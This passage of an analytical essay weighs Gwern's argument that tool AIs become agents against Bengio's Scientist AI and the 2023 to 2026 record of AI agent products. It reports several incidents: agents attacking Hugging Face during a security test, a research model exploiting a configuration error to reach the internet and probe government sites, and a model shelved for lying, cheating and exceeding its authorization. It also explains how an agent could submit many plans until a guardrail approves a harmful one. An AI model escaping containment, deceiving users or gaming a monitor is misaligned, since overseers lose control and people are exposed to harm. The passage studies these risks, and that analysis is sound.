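Nick Bostrom objected to the same idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Gwern quotes. He argued that the tasks in a modern economy are too many and change too quickly for anyone to write special software for each, so a system that can learn new tasks would have a great advantage. Bostrom has been right about the models, since one language model now translates, writes code and plays unfamiliar games. Drexler's picture fits their use better, because a scaffold usually gives the model one task, certain tools and a budget. But a narrow task doesn't guarantee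 limited behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had each been given one in a cybersecurity test.

Drexler has since written that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably. He uses the idea of AI services to show that people could also have very capable systems that they can inspect and manage, possibly as a counterweight to the dangerous ones.

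A related view is that people will turn predictors into agents, but that this is a comparatively good outcome because the goal comes from the scaffold, and the scaffold's owner can change it. A predictor does take on the aims of the characters it imitates, but those aims should matter little unless the prompt keeps it in one role for a whole task. Agent loops tend to keep the predictor in one role, and reinforcement learning adds tendencies that don't come from the scaffold. The view is therefore most convincing for a model trained only to predict.

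### Scientist AI in 2026

Scientist AI is an attempt to build such a model on purpose. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal to develop it. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026 it secured 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany. The money will pay for more researchers, computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

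Karnofsky's tool searches for the action that maximizes P and then displays it, whereas Scientist AI's central model, the Predictor, only estimates how probable statements are. Any search for a good action takes place in separate code that people can inspect. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) compares this difference to the one between a scientist, who tries to understand the world, and an agent, who tries to change it.

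First, software rewrites most of the training texts as records of what somebody said. In an example from *AI Safety*, a company's claim that its product is safe becomes the statement that the company made this claim on a certain date. Whether the product is safe is a separate question, which the Predictor answers from all the evidence. The software writes only things like direct measurements, proofs and hypotheses as plain factual statements. This is meant to let the model learn that people have goals and biases without adopting them.

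The Predictor then learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement given prior assumptions and all the data. For hard questions, a second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as the outline of a proof, and the Predictor evaluates them. Proposing intermediate statements is one of the internal choices that Gwern recommends, and it improves the answer without giving the system a goal that depends on what happens afterwards.

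The crucial requirement, called *consequence invariance*, is that training never rewards an answer for its effects. This rules out YouTube's method of learning from the effects of recommendations, and most of the reinforcement learning behind current agents. It also gives up some of the advantages in Gwern's second argument, because the Predictor can't learn by trying its answers out on the world. The surrounding code could still propose experiments for people to run.

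Finally, a guardrail decides whether to release an answer or permit an action. It compares the predicted probability of harm if the system answers with the probability if it withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the system stays silent if the increase exceeds a threshold α. If an answer would raise the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the increase is about 2.3, so a threshold of 2 would block it. The same threshold would allow an answer that raised the risk from 20 to 60 percent, because that increase is only 1.8. A system that operates in dangerous situations would therefore need a lower threshold or a further rule.

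The safety argument is that a harmful Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many separate questions, and training does not push it towards that pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster requires 20 particular underestimates, each with an independent 5 percent chance of occurring. The chance of all 20 is about 1 in 10²⁶. Real errors can share a cause, such as a gap in the data, and are then far from independent. The theorem does not make this simple independence assumption, but it does assume that dangerous Predictors are rare among those that training could produce. Bengio and colleagues support that assumption with plausibility arguments.

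They also acknowledge limits. They list requirements for the method of rewriting the training texts but don't have a finished algorithm. The guarantee concerns harm as the ideal posterior would predict it, so hazards that the data doesn't reveal can go unnoticed. The proof doesn't cover misuse or honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

If the guardrail works, it would address the Amdahl's law problem, because a model can review plans far faster than a person can. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that the guardrail could in principle monitor any agent, however that agent was built. LawZero would then not have to persuade people to choose tools over agents.

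If a guardrail that checks an agent's plans occasionally clears a harmful one, an agent that submits enough plans can get a harmful plan approved. This is the same safety hacking that Wachi and colleagues found with filters and best-of-n. The proof covers only danger from the Predictor itself, so the surrounding code would need its own limits on how many plans it may try and how strongly it may favour the highest-scoring one.

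## What companies built and customers bought, 2023 to 2026

If Gwern's economic argument is right, developers should have turned their chat assistants into agents as soon as the models were good enough, and customers should have paid for them. Between 2023 and 2026 the large developers did move toward agents, and their revenue rose steeply. But agents have increased activity much more than finished products or profits, and people still often have to step in.

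### From plug-ins to agents

ChatGPT could only reply with text when OpenAI released it in November 2022. The table lists some of the main steps that followed at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Date | Product | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plug-ins (OpenAI) | Look up current information, run code and use outside services |
| October 2024 | Computer use (Anthropic) | Operate a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing |
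| December 2024 | Project Mariner and Jules (Google) | Use a web browser and repair code, as early prototypes |
| January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | Fill in forms and place orders in a browser |
| February 2025 | Deep Research (OpenAI) | Read many websites and write a report |
| February 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Edit and run the code in a programmer's project |
| May 2025 | Codex (OpenAI) | Work on several coding tasks at once |
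| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | Combine browsing, research and conversation |

The companies mostly explained these products by saying how they would be useful. OpenAI presented plug-ins as a way for a model to reach information too recent or too personal to be in its training data, and to take limited actions at a user's request. Anthropic argued that much work happens on computers, and that a model with general computer skills wouldn't need a special tool for each task. Google announced its Gemini 2.0 models for an "agentic era", in which a model would plan several steps ahead and act for the user under supervision.

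These products reduced the user's role gradually. Operator handed control back to the user to enter passwords and payment details. Claude Code requires approval by default before it edits a file or runs a command, but a programmer can turn off most of these approval steps. Whether such a product works as a tool or an agent now depends partly on a setting, which users can change as they come to trust the software.

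The models also became much better at such work. In October 2024, Anthropic's model completed 14.9 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, using only screenshots. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 75 percent on a corrected version of the test, slightly above the human baseline of 72.4 percent.

OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. Anthropic has a similar aim. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) examines the prospectus for the company's share sale and concludes that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to develop better AI. By his account, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The claim is very close to Gwern's argument about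 competition, but companies have to warn investors in a prospectus of anything that might go wrong, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic would lose.

### What customers pay for

Anthropic's accounts are the best public evidence of demand. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, much of the growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work.

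These figures don't separate agents from chat. Most of the revenue comes from customers who pay for each token the model reads or writes, but that includes companies that have Claude sort incoming emails one prompt at a time as well as those running agents. Claude Code came out at the start of the year in which revenue grew twelvefold and probably contributed a lot to that growth, but the models behind all of Anthropic's products also improved in the same period.

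Payment by the token does give a developer a reason to sell agents. Because an agent loop resends its history at every step, the cost of a long task adds up quickly. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on, so over T steps it reads

1,000 × T(T + 1)/2

tokens. That comes to 1.275 million for a task of 50 steps, and doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. Actual bills grow more slowly, because developers charge less for text the model has recently read and scaffolds compress long histories. Even so, one agent task can bring in as much as hundreds of chat questions. At OpenAI itself, where researchers use coding agents all day, the median researcher in August 2026 used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research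 acceleration* (2026).

The same bills deter some customers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that about one in five of the 1,719 people surveyed by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026 said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Prices per token have fallen, but the number of tokens has risen faster. In November 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its flagship model by 20 percent, and its cheaper model came within half a point of the flagship on one coding test at about a fifth of the cost (Webtekno, *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*). Such competition should make agents affordable for more customers.

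The McKinsey survey is also the best evidence on who has adopted agents, which it defines as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Forty percent of respondents at firms with revenue above $1 billion said their firm was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share stayed at 22 percent among respondents at smaller firms. Larger firms may be ahead because they have more departments in which to try agents, or more programmers to connect them to existing systems.

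Chat is still more widespread than agents. Of all respondents, 47 percent said their organisation was scaling chatbots across the whole enterprise, compared with about 20 percent each for agents and for software coding agents. So far, firms have mostly used agents alongside chat instead of replacing it. Gwern predicted that people will systematically prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". Adoption so far is weaker than that, although many firms may consider agents considerably worse for most of their work today.

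Adoption has grown, but the share of respondents who attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI was 37 percent, about the same as in 2025, even though 80 percent said that AI had made them personally more productive. In the previous survey, 32 percent had expected AI to help reduce their workforce over the following year, but only 14 percent reported that it had. The 14 percent figure should have been higher if agents had been replacing many of the people who check and approve work.

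About 6 percent of respondents said that AI contributed at least 5 percent of operating profit and that its value was significant. These high performers were 2.7 times as likely as the others to be scaling agents outside software coding, as the economic argument predicts, but they were also more likely to have decided when a person must check a model's output. The group has only 92 members, all the answers are self-reported, and these firms did many other things differently.

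### More code than finished software

Agents have spread furthest in software, which also allows a more direct test. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. *Commits*, or saved changes to a project, rose 40 percent with autocomplete, which suggests the next few words or lines. The cumulative rise was 140 percent once developers also had interactive agents, and 180 percent with autonomous agents.

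Most of this gain came before the move from interactive to autonomous agents. Interactive agents raised commits by about 71 percent over the level with autocomplete. Autonomous agents then raised them by about another 17 percent, which took the total gain from 140 to 180 percent. Autonomous agents are newer, so developers may not have learned to use them well yet.

Much less of the extra code reached users. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the results, projects rose by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, with zero meaning not at all.

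A small calculation shows how tight a bottleneck this is. Let a be AI effort and h human effort, both relative to their starting levels. If the two begin with equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ a⁻³ + ½ h⁻³)^(−1/3)

With human effort unchanged and AI effort 2.8 times as high, output rises by 24 percent. With unlimited AI effort, it would rise by only 26 percent. Amdahl's law has the same form, with −1 in place of −3 and −1/3, and would give increases of 47 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second. The equal weights are invented, so it means little that 24 percent is close to the measured 30 percent. But if the estimate is right, human effort limits software production even more than Gwern assumed.

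This supports his premise that the person becomes the bottleneck, but it doesn't follow that firms would release more software by removing the person. The human work includes deciding what to build and whether it is any good, as well as approving an agent's changes. Agents may also save their work in smaller pieces, which would inflate the number of commits and could explain part of the difference. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no rise in total use, and faster approval would not help with a shortage of users.

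OpenAI measured a similar pattern among its own researchers. By August 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 working days for every working day of human labour. Researchers ran more experiments, and so few still asked colleagues for technical help that one team stopped its help sessions. But high-level planning remained a very small part of the agents' work. OpenAI reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

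If all those interventions were necessary, an agent left alone would lose more than half of its successes on such tasks, which might well make it "considerably worse" than one with a person watching. But some of the interventions were probably only convenient, because a researcher who sees an agent going the wrong way will correct it at once rather than wait to see whether it recovers. The exact share is uncertain because an AI classifier judged success and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, and agents may need people less as those rates continue to rise.

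Progress has disappointed at least one large buyer and builder of agents. In July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that agent development over the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" (The Next Web, *Zuckerberg says Meta’s AI agent progress is slower than expected*). He was explaining the shortcomings of a reorganisation that had relied on faster progress. His remark concerns the speed of change at one company. Meta had bet heavily on agents because it expected the demand that Gwern describes.

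### Two pauses and a shelved model

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* claimed that the pressure to adopt agents would outlast the fear of disasters. The first real test of that claim came in the second half of 2026, when OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models after its agents got out of control.

The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. On 7 August, it further restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, processor use for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week, but use for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. By these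 figures, the other models had already been using about three times as much computation as the Astra-class models, and total use fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI concludes that when new controls restrict one use of computing power, that power will move to other uses.

A restriction on one model therefore burdens a developer less than it seems to, which makes such restrictions easier to adopt. For the same reason, they do little to slow development as a whole unless they cover every model that could use the same processors.

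The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

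In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model's greatest expected improvement was in handling tasks without human assistance. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. The company also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because a business that gives an agent access to its systems needs to know that the agent will stay within its permissions.

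OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after a delay of less than two months and a few days before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading. During the delay it had released GPT-6.1 Sol, the smaller model of the same generation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the two companies as competing fiercely for business customers. OpenAI advertised Astra as better than Anthropic's best model at multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

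In August, Anthropic reported that it too had stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, after incidents with its own models. In September the heads of both companies called for a slower pace. But by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down on its own and considers a slowdown useless unless the whole industry joins. A company might behave this way because it took the danger seriously but feared losing customers to a rival, or because it merely wanted to appear responsible, and the prospectus is not enough to tell which is true.

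The pauses show that a serious incident can outweigh commercial pressure for days or weeks. All of them came after agents had broken into something or escaped their restrictions, and the companies used the time to improve containment and monitoring. Neither company went back to tool AI. The US government offered little support for a longer halt. President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

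### Laws that require a person

The law can require a firm to keep a reviewer even when dropping the review would save money. California adopted such a requirement on 30 September 2026 in the No Robo Bosses Act. From July 2027, an employer in the state may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the result with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files and interviews. The employer may not use a result that the person can't corroborate.

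The law covers software that produces a score, a classification or a recommendation. Such software is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and the law is designed to stop employers from firing someone based on output that nobody has checked. Shortly before the bill became law, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) wrote in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other US state had such a ban.

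The new law is narrow. Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring, evaluations and job assignments, as well as independent contractors. The new law doesn't define when an employer relies "primarily" on a system, so the courts will probably have to. It also doesn't apply to agents that write software, answer customers or buy supplies, which are among the uses businesses are paying for.

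The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires that people be able to oversee *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. However, an amendment has postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. A person's formal presence may not be enough. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that this person "needs a real job". Someone who must approve hundreds of recommendations a day, without time to examine them or authority to refuse them, satisfies the wording of such a rule but catches few errors.

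### Predictions that the market has not tested

Gwern's claim that agents will be more intelligent than tools is harder to judge from sales. A fair comparison would need two systems of similar cost, one trained only to predict and one also trained to act. Customers don't have that choice among leading products. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra in both ChatGPT Work and Codex, so someone who only wants advice gets the same model as someone who wants an agent. LawZero's Scientist AI might eventually serve as the system trained only to predict, but LawZero doesn't sell a leading model yet.

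These figures also exclude military use. Gwern expected the Pentagon to move gradually towards fully autonomous drones, because operators are hard to recruit and an opponent's machines may react faster than a person can. Sales of office software are poor evidence for or against this prediction, because an army that waits for human approval may lose a battle, which is more serious than the business a firm may lose by keeping a reviewer.

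Gwern's most important prediction for tool AI is that firms will eventually stop checking agents' work, even where mistakes are rare but do serious harm. The record can't confirm this yet, because agents still need frequent correction, and that may be the only reason some firms keep human reviewers. If hospitals, banks and power companies keep their reviewers once agents can do such work reliably without help, then liability and caution are stronger reasons for review than Gwern supposed.

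From January 2027, California employers who lay off many workers because of automation must name the occupations and job functions the technology is taking over, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The state will publish summaries. If checking and approval make up a growing share of the listed functions, firms are removing human reviewers, as Gwern predicted. The lists won't cover firms that keep the same staff but give them less time to check each result.
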